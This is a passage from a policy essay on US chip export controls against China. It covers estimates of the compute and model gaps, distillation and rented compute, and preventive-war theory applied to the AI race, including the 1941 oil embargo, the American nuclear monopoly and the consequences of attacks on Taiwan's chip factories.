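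The Brookings argument still has some force, because much of it was conditional. It starts from a Foreign Affairs article by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They wrote that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time. Sullivan favours strict controls and was appalled by the H200 decision. But steady improvement in models isn't enough to justify the strictest controls on these grounds, because models could improve for decades with China always six months behind. The controls would then give only a limited advantage and would still have the drawbacks that Brookings describes.

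### The gap in compute

In 2025 CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of that year and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The Chinese total consisted of 2.7 million weaker Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei chips. It left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, so it understated what Chinese companies could use. But the projection also counted all chips equally, although the American chips were faster on average. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027.

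Most later estimates convert all chips into H100s by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. This ignores differences in memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One analyst added up the chips China had bought, smuggled, made and rented. Another estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two were surprised that their totals nearly matched, but said they would be "shocked" if the number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

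80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice and publishes on the risks of AI, put the American advantage at about sixteen to one in the autumn of 2026. Rhodium expect it to be only six to one in 2027 if the controls remain as leaky as before. Some of the difference is probably because Rhodium compare the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

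In December 2026 Rhodium calculated what this ratio would be in 2030 under two policies, each with slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. Under a transactional policy, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. Rhodium assumes that Washington would also have to stop smuggling and unregulated rental under this second policy.

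| American compute relative to Chinese | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chips | 2030, fast growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Transactional policy | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

If the American total stays the same, a rise in the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6:1 to 12:1 means that Chinese companies lose half their compute. Rhodium must therefore expect about half of China's supply in 2027 to come through channels that strict enforcement would close. By 2030, Chinese chip production would matter about as much as American policy. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leads to the same 5:1 ratio as the transactional policy with slow growth. The ratio would reach 17:1 only if Washington enforced the controls strictly and Chinese chipmakers did badly even though the controls would send them more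 customers.

CSIS also questioned whether national chip totals are the right measure. China can be far behind overall and still compete if it gives one developer enough chips to train a leading model. In 2025 China could probably match the largest American training clusters, which had about 100,000 chips, and it might later build clusters several times larger. But a single leading model may need millions of chips by 2030, and a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips would then no longer be enough.

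### The gap between models

Most estimates put Chinese models about three to ten months behind American ones. Epoch found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Some of the lower figures are for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI once estimated that these were three months behind the best closed models, and later gave an average of four months for the period since January 2026. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI has released one too, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones and found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to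 NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Percentages can make the gap look much smaller. The Next Web (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 per cent in March, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. A difference of 39 points normally means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch mention that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini at about the same rate, although the smaller model does much worse on some other tests.

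The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a similar comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence, which had found an average gap of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. These percentages don't measure how long China would need to catch up.

Chinese models also do better on tests whose questions are public. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps unintentionally. The American government found a similar gap in a study published in May 2026. The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth, because a developer cannot train a model on questions the developer has never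 seen.

By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the overall gap could reach nine months. The research firm Artificial Analysis gave the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese model 47. The firm had recently changed its method, which lowered the Chinese scores somewhat, so not all of that difference was new. All these estimates exclude unreleased models that companies use internally.

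### Why so many chips have bought so short a lead

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China would be about 13 months behind if compute were all that mattered, but the actual gap is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The institute estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips.

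These figures fit a simple rule: every doubling of the American advantage in compute adds a little over three months to the lead. A ratio of sixteen to one is four doublings, or 13 months. If China had four times as many chips, the ratio would be four to one, which is two doublings, or six and a half months. The rule is crude and may not hold for much larger ratios, but it shows how a very large advantage in chips can produce a modest lead.

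Part of the reason is that following takes less compute than leading. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security explains in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that each advance at the frontier takes more compute than the last, while the compute needed to reach any given level keeps falling. A Chinese developer half a year behind can therefore reach the same level with fewer chips.

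Epoch considered how a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up. The company might have better ideas, and a shortage of chips does force engineers to be efficient, as DeepSeek has shown. But the richer companies can run more experiments, and they pay young researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The poorer company could also copy its rivals' ideas. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But American companies can also copy Chinese ones, and more easily when Chinese developers publish their models and methods.

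Distillation helps the follower more than the leader. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 80 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent after training on R1's answers, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 per cent. Epoch concluded that distillation might reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It works less well for long chains of reasoning, which a model has to learn partly by trial and error. American companies can also prevent others from distilling their strongest models by keeping those models to themselves.

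Chinese companies have also had far more chips than you might expect from the export rules. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. These cards are made for gamers and designers and fall just below the legal limits. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that TSMC had earlier made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a front company. He estimated that these gave China as much computing power as a million H100s.

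Renting has been even more important. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that many Chinese customers had reserved compute in South-East Asia for five to seven years. Like the estimates Miller cites, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share of Chinese compute in November 2026 at a fifth. The share rises to a third for compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. These estimates are very uncertain, since about a week earlier ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* had put the rented share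 of the total at two-fifths.

Like Lambert, Heim argues that the controls do less to stop a company from training one good model than to stop it from serving that model to many customers. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched them on Arena that February, but on Epoch's index no Chinese model had reached the frontier by the end of the year.

Analysts disagree about whether the model gap will stay short. The consultancy SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new generation. Epoch thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because American companies were building data centres on a huge scale and China could not expand chip production quickly. Past gaps may not predict future ones if American companies are also getting better at preventing distillation and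 the US government cuts off Chinese access to rented chips.

### Whether Chinese developers are already slowing down

On November 26, 2026, a week after the remote-access rule took effect, Reuters reported on delays at two leading Chinese developers, in a story The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expected the interval to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027.

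On the evidence in Reuters' report, the new rule did not cause Zhipu's delay. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, and said the chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu had postponed the model because the company had less access to chips. Existing data centres still had until February 2027 to obtain licences, so the rule had hardly begun to limit the compute in use. All of Reuters' information about schedules comes from a few anonymous sources, and neither company responded to questions.

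The safeguards seem to have had an effect. A source told Reuters that Moonshot found it increasingly hard to get training data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and had turned to Google's and Meta's. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, which it attributes to a new architecture.

The rule had also begun to deter new projects. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to four countries in South-East Asia. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, bankers were reconsidering a loan for chips that a Singaporean company planned to rent to ByteDance.

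Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two measures to work at different speeds. He told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that safeguards against distillation mainly affect the final stages of training, so they can delay updates to existing models fairly soon. A shortage of rented chips does the most harm to the long first stage, in which a developer builds a new model. The November rule would therefore mainly affect the models of 2027.

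Some companies will suffer more than others. In the same article, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have worked with Huawei to train models on its Ascend chips. DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips. If V5 is competitive, Chinese developers will have a way to train leading models without Nvidia, though Huawei would still have to make enough chips for all those developers.

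### How long the lead could become

ChinaTalk calculated that, by the end of 2028, the November rule would delay the growth of China's most useful compute by a little over a month for every tenth of the rented compute it stops. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of that rented compute. Loopholes could shorten the delay. The exemption for systems that recommend videos might cover a good deal of ByteDance's computing if officials read it generously, and the rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the rule to affect the gap between US and Chinese models less than it affects compute, because distillation and stolen models would still help China.

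The rule of thumb from the previous figures gives similar results for Rhodium's two policies. Raising the ratio from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027 would add about three months to the American lead. In 2030, the lead would be about six months longer under strict enforcement than under the transactional policy if Chinese chip production grew slowly, and less than three months longer if it grew fast. Even under the highest of these estimates, China would be roughly a year behind, or somewhat more if American companies also stopped distillation.

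Anthropic makes a larger claim, that action against both distillation and evasion of the controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Twelve months is close to what the rule of thumb gives for a compute advantage of sixteen to one without distillation. By the same rule, a 24-month lead would require an American advantage of about 170 to one, ten times the largest in Rhodium's scenarios. Anthropic presumably expects AI to speed up its own development, which it says is already beginning to happen. Without that acceleration, export controls could make the American lead longer and more valuable but would be unlikely to make it decisive.

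A country could also gain a decisive advantage by running more copies of its AI models, even if its rival's models were just as good. If a model could do the work of a skilled engineer, a country with twelve times the compute could put roughly twelve times as many copies to work on weapons, factories or better AI. Distillation doesn't remove this difference, because a distilled model still needs chips to run on. The advantage would take time to strengthen an army or an economy, and China would have useful AI of its own during that time.

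An American lead would also be hard to judge from Beijing. Chinese officials can look up how American models score on public tests, but they can only estimate how many chips American companies use for automated research, and the most capable models may not have been released.

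## Why a state that is falling behind may strike first

A Chinese government that feared the American lead would have to act before it knew how large the lead would be. Political scientists call a war begun on that basis preventive, because the state fights now in the expectation that it will be weaker later. In a pre-emptive war, the state believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's bombing of Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near its border. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive, since any Iraqi bomb was years away.

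Writers on AI sometimes confuse pre-emptive war with preventive war. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one country develops superintelligence, although the danger it describes is mostly preventive war. The distinction matters because a government that fears a slow decline can usually wait a few months to see whether its forecast is coming true, while one that expects an attack within days has little choice about when to act.

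### Why the two sides may be unable to make a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that wars are expensive. If two countries quarrel over a province, and both know that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the province's value sixty-forty and avoid the cost of fighting. Some such deal nearly always exists. An explanation of war therefore has to show why a country couldn't do better by negotiating, not only that it might gain from fighting.

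Part of Fearon's answer is that governments know things about their own strength that they cannot easily prove. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army would fight. They could not have convinced the Russians without revealing how they meant to attack, and Russia, sure of its superiority, refused to compromise. An American president trying to assure Beijing that the lead in AI was small would have a similar problem, because Beijing could never be sure it had seen every unreleased model.

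The rest of Fearon's answer is the commitment problem, which matters more here. A country that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later, because no court or police force can enforce it. Its rival may not fear invasion, but in Fearon's phrase it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the balance of power has changed.

German leaders were willing to risk a war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia's army to keep growing. Russia might have calmed them by promising never to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could have broken that promise at little risk. Everyone could see this, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. This problem could arise even if neither side misread the other's intentions. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive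 war. The political scientist James Fearon is more cautious about 1914. He notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so the fear of decline probably made them more willing to gamble without causing the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large and how fast a change in power has to be. Let d be the share of everything in dispute that a war would destroy. Let Δ be the amount by which the rising country's chance of winning a war increases between one round of bargaining and the next. If both countries care about the future almost as much as about the present, the declining one prefers to fight now when

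Δ × (1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the state falling behind loses by waiting, and the right side is what a war destroys. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make striking first worthwhile. If it would destroy half, no rise is large enough, since a probability cannot go up by more than 100 points. This is somewhat reassuring about all-out war between nuclear powers, but less so about a limited attack if the attacker believes the war will stay limited.

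The speed of a shift in power matters because the rising country can concede only so much at a time. Suppose again that a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If the rising country's chance of winning jumped by 40 points in one step, even conceding everything in dispute for that round would not make up for what its rival was about to lose. If the same 40 points came in four steps of ten, the rising country could make a concession at each step, and its rival would never have a good reason to fight. An American lead that grew over twenty years would therefore be much less dangerous than one that grew as much in six months, as might happen with recursive self-improvement.

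Powell also showed that pre-emption works in much the same way. Fearon compares it to two gunmen who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunman who holds his fire suddenly loses power because he gives the other the chance to shoot first.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make the choice easier to follow. Suppose China values being level with the United States in AI at 100 and being far behind at 20. A strike would cost it 40, counting everything from lost trade to the risk of a wider war. Let q be the chance that the strike stops the American lead. The strike pays when

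q × (value of being level − value of being behind) > cost of the strike.

If q is 0.3, the expected gain from striking is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is less than the cost of 40, so China holds back. If q is 0.6, the expected gain is 48, so China strikes. The gain equals the cost when q is 0.5. In the formula for Thompson's argument, L is the expected gain and W + D − P is the cost.

Suppose that a strike has a 60 per cent chance of success (q = 0.6) and the United States offers China a deal, perhaps a share of the profits from AI or a guarantee of its security. If the deal is worth more than about 13 to China, it raises the value of being behind above 33. The expected gain from a strike then falls below the 40 needed to justify one, and China holds back. This assumes that the United States would honour the deal even after a failed strike. If a strike cancelled the deal, any deal worth more than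 8 would be enough. The United States also does better by offering the deal than by risking a strike. If its lead is worth 180 to it and equality 100, a 60 per cent chance of losing the lead is an expected loss of 48, before any war damage, while the deal requires it to give up about 13.

But China would receive most of the 13 after the American lead had become secure. By then a strike could no longer undo the lead, so q would be close to zero and the United States could break its promise without risk. Chinese leaders who foresee this will consider the promise worthless and strike while they can.

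According to Fearon, a state that is gaining power can avert an attack by handing some of that power to its rival. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. Chips installed in China would transfer power in this way, but chips that China rents abroad would not, because Washington can cut off access to them.

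Other policies change other numbers. The changes in this table are invented too, and q starts at 0.6.

| Change | Number affected | Expected gain | Cost | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48 | 40 | Yes |
| Stricter controls enlarge the American lead | Being behind falls from 20 to 10 | 54 | 40 | Yes |
| Chip sales give China more AI | Being behind rises from 20 to 35 | 39 | 40 | No |
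| Allies threaten stronger retaliation | Cost rises from 40 to 50 | 48 | 50 | No |
| Companies spread factories and data centres over more places | q falls from 0.6 to 0.45 | 36 | 40 | No |

Some policies change several numbers at once. Chip controls, for instance, also lower the cost of a strike by making China less dependent on Taiwan. The same calculation applies to sabotage, which the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on, though both the cost and q may be lower for sabotage.

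The values also depend on who is deciding. Powell describes a ruling faction that chooses a war its country would be better off without, because winning would improve the faction's chance of staying in power. If the leaders of the Communist Party thought that American AI could bring down their government, they might value being behind at well below 20, regardless of how other Chinese people valued it.

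### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

The American oil embargo on Japan is the closest historical case to an export control that ended in war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in America, and officials then refused to release money for oil. The historian Jonathan Utley has argued that Roosevelt had not meant to cut Japan off completely and that officials below him turned the freeze into an embargo. The US Navy's head of war planning had warned that an embargo would probably lead Japan to attack Malaya and the Dutch East Indies fairly soon.

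Japan had enough oil in storage for about two years, or less if it went to war. Its naval staff also expected to lose ground at sea, because the US Congress had voted in 1940 to build an enormous fleet. The staff estimated that the Japanese navy was about 70 per cent as large as the American one in late 1941 and would be only 30 per cent as large by 1944. At a conference before the emperor in September 1941, Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, brought up the siege of Osaka Castle in 1614. The defenders had accepted a peace, the besiegers had filled in the castle's moats, and the next summer the besiegers came back and destroyed it. Nagano did not want Japan to accept a peace like that. His fear is an example of the commitment problem, in which a declining state can't rely on a rival to keep a peace once the rival has grown stronger.

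Both governments looked for a deal. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, and the State Department drafted a three-month truce. Washington then dropped the draft and demanded that Japan withdraw from China. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering while Japanese forces seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) argues that Japan's leaders were rational. They knew they might well be defeated, but they thought the alternative was worse.

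Japan's decision to attack in 1941 fits the theory well. The American oil embargo left Japan with almost nothing to gain by waiting, and Japan could calculate when its oil would run out. Chip controls put less time pressure on China, because chips aren't used up as oil is. China could keep using the chips it had for years and go on making its own. Japan could hope to capture oil, while missile strikes on Taiwan would leave no Taiwanese chips for anyone. Unlike the United States and China today, neither side had nuclear weapons in 1941. Japan also had to choose between a new war and a humiliating retreat from its war in China, and Washington has demanded nothing comparable of Beijing.

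### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. Some officers, scientists and writers wanted to force a confrontation before that happened. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, for a time favoured threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons.

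President Truman never adopted the idea. According to figures that the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982, the United States had 13 atomic bombs in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later. It could not be sure of winning with so few. American intelligence also thought there was plenty of time. In July 1949 it estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949.

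*A "Wasting Asset"*, a 1988 article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, showed that much of the serious American discussion of preventive war against the Soviet Union came after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. NSC-68, the government's 1950 strategy review, rejected a surprise attack as morally repugnant and unlikely to bring victory. That summer the navy secretary publicly favoured starting a war to compel peace, and Truman soon told the country that he did not believe in preventive war.

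His successor, President Eisenhower, was less sure. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower accepted that the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried that the cost of doing so forever might lead to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. Even without a sudden shift in power, a country may attack because an endless arms race would be worse for it than war. Eisenhower did not attack, and in 1954 his government formally ruled out preventive war.

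The United States thought about striking the Soviet Union while only the Americans had nuclear weapons, so a leader can also have a motive to strike first. Otherwise the comparison with AI is fairly weak. The nuclear monopoly was bound to end, whereas a lead in AI might grow. A nuclear test also leaves traces in the air, and an American aircraft detected them within a week of the first Soviet test. Neither Washington nor Beijing will have an instrument that detects when the other country's AI has crossed a threshold.

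### American and Soviet plans to strike China

By the early 1960s China was about to build a nuclear bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over whether to stop it in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was alarmed, and in July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China or at least tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials went on to study air raids and sabotage by teams from Taiwan.

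Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought that a few Chinese bombs would barely change the balance of power, and that a raid would only delay the programme by some years. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites. In September 1964 the president's senior advisers agreed to let China test its bomb rather than attack without provocation, and China tested it a month later. The bomb contained enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so a raid might well have concentrated on the wrong plants.

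In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, Soviet leaders considered a strike on China's nuclear sites. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing for a time in October. The strike did not happen, and Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis for the research organisation CNA in 2010, thinks Moscow used the threats mainly to push China into talks about the border, which began that October.

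In both episodes a much stronger country considered attacking a few known sites in a weaker one and decided against it. China would be attacking the interests of a stronger country, which ought to make it more careful. But American officials could stay calm in 1964 because the United States remained far ahead even after China built its first bombs. Chinese leaders would not have that reassurance if they believed that AI would soon put them at America's mercy.

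### Whether a forecast is reason enough

Governments sometimes attack because of a threat they only predict. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and in June 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Neither Iraq nor Iran could harm the United States nearly as much as a nuclear power could. Against strong rivals, leaders have more often waited, because a war is certain to do harm and the danger they fear may never arrive. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon cites, concluded that the fear of decline is rarely enough to cause a war without some other quarrel. For China and the United States, that quarrel could be over Taiwan.

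Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added another reason for doubt in *Known Unknowns* (2014). The rising country usually chooses whether to build the weapons that will change the balance of power. If its rival can see what it is building, the threat of war may deter the rising country. War becomes more likely when the rival has to guess what is being built, as China would have to with American AI.

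Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this theory to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought that a country was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND published the same findings as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

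The finding about monopolies is evidence against Thompson's view that the follower would attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a successful chip ban might put China in more danger than Taiwan. If the United States had AGI and expected to lose the military advantage it gave, it would have a reason to use that advantage before China caught up. It might also run less risk than China would, since AGI could help protect it from retaliation. American leaders had a similar opportunity in the late 1940s and did not take it, though their weapons were much less decisive than those imagined in these scenarios.

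Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) pointed out in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, that the RAND analysis depends heavily on what leaders believe. An attack is most likely if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power quickly, and expect whoever gets there first to keep the advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because the better they explain how powerful AI might become, the more reason they give leaders to consider an attack.

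There is some evidence from RAND's exercises that belief affects policy. Participants advised the American government on how to react to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that they recommended a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country that had it. But recommending a policy in an exercise is much easier than starting a war.

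Katzke (2025) also argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence gives a rival a reason to fight. Katzke is still hopeful, and calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did. Fearon (1995) wrote that states should be able to solve a pure trust dilemma fairly easily by talking to each other. A commitment problem is harder, because whoever got superintelligence first might gain by breaking its word. Katzke's hope therefore depends on both countries seeing the race as dangerous even for the winner.

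### How bad it would be to fall behind

Fearon himself doubts that AI can shift power as far as these arguments require. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a country which can destroy some of its enemy's cities will remain dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's AI. To disarm it, the enemy would have to find and destroy almost all its nuclear weapons in a single attack, without being able to test that attack first. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys and make some of its moves at random. Even if the enemy's missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first does not justify "present-day panic".

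*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly argues that even an early superintelligence would probably leave a nuclear rival with dozens of usable warheads. China had more than 600 in 2024, by the Pentagon's count. In the worked example, those warheads keep the value of being behind well above zero, because Washington could not safely threaten China's survival. They would help China less in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, where a nuclear threat would be less believable. IAPS thinks a jump in American AI that surprises China is unlikely but possible. In that case, Beijing would have no forecast to act on and no time to prevent it.

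Other contributors to the volume are less reassured than Fearon. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so Beijing might attack if it thought its missiles were about to become useless, even if they weren't. Sarah Kreps expects the greatest danger in the period before AGI, when each government has to guess how far the other has progressed. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments careless.

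A country can also try to make falling behind less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI instead of relying entirely on developing it first. Their concern is American security, but the same reasoning applies to China. If China were confident that it could defend itself against better AI, being behind would seem less bad and it would have less to gain from a strike. Some in Washington would no doubt find a more secure China harder to deal with.

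### What China's leaders seem to believe

None of this will lead to a war if Xi Jinping and the people around him don't expect AI to be decisive, and the public evidence suggests they don't expect it to be soon. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to a technology whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he emphasised self-reliance and practical applications. That July, he asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars. The government's AI Plus plan, released in August, is mostly about getting people to use AI. It aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

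Beijing's actions have mostly matched these statements, since it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the American chips on offer. A government that expected decisive AI within two or three years would more likely have taken every chip it could get, although fear of depending on an American supplier might have held it back.

Some Chinese executives are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. Xi has met Liang, so he has presumably heard such views, but his published policies do not seem to be based on them.

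Public documents are an imperfect guide to what China's secretive leaders think, and a crash programme to build superintelligence would probably not appear in a list of economic targets. The leaders could also change their minds much faster than they could build a chip industry. An impressive American model, or a year in which Chinese developers visibly fell behind, might be enough to change them. If the leaders began to take American talk of "super intelligence" and of winning literally, they would see being behind as worse, whether or not superintelligence was near.

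## What an attack on Taiwan's chip factories would achieve

If China's leaders came to believe that American AI would soon be decisive, attacking TSMC would make sense only if it removed the American lead. Thompson imagines China wrecking the factories with missiles, without invading. China could also blockade Taiwan or try to conquer it, with different effects on who gets chips.

### Destruction, blockade and invasion

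Destroying the factories would stop nearly all production of the AI chips that American companies design, probably for years. A new factory takes two to three years to build. Once the machines are in place, engineers may need up to another year to get a production line working properly, according to TrendForce (2025). Many of the people who know how to do this live in Taiwan and might not survive a war or be able to leave. China would gain no chips from such an attack and would lose the ones it still buys from TSMC.

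A blockade would leave the factories standing but cut off their exports and their supply of materials. Bloomberg Economics, in a report republished by Insurance Journal (2026), expects the world's chip inventories would run out within weeks, and idle factories could need months to resume exports after the blockade ended. China could offer to end a blockade in return for concessions, perhaps including looser export controls, but it could not make that offer if it had destroyed the factories. The United States and its allies might try to break the blockade, however. Bloomberg thinks a total blockade is unlikely because it could lead to war and still not give China control of Taiwan.

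China might also gradually take control of traffic to Taiwan while still letting AI chips reach America. *Flipping the Script*, from the newsletter Doomberg (2026), quotes a scenario of this kind by Eyck Freymann in *Foreign Affairs*, in which Washington has to decide whether to start a fight over China's control. America would keep its lead, but Beijing could threaten to stop the shipments at any time.

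Only an invasion could bring unification. Bloomberg thinks it might damage the factories even if China tried to spare them, since many military targets are close by, and that engineers might refuse to work. Any factories China captured intact would still need foreign materials, spare parts and technicians. Freymann adds that the United States could disable the factories to keep China from using them, but that this would cause a financial panic. An invasion would therefore probably cut American companies off from Taiwan's chips as thoroughly as missile strikes would, and bring China few AI chips.

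### The chips already installed

An attack on the factories would stop the flow of new chips but leave those already in American data centres. To remove them, China would have to attack the data centres as well.

The flow of new chips matters because it is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the world's stock will grow at about the same rate, and the chips sold in the next twelve months will add one and a half times as much compute as everything installed so far. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew even faster in 2025, when it tripled.

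In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimated that the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. He estimated that China had about one million in chips of its own design and almost another million in chips rented in South-East Asia. China also has imported and smuggled chips, and the host, Jordan Schneider, concluded that the American advantage was at least ten to one.

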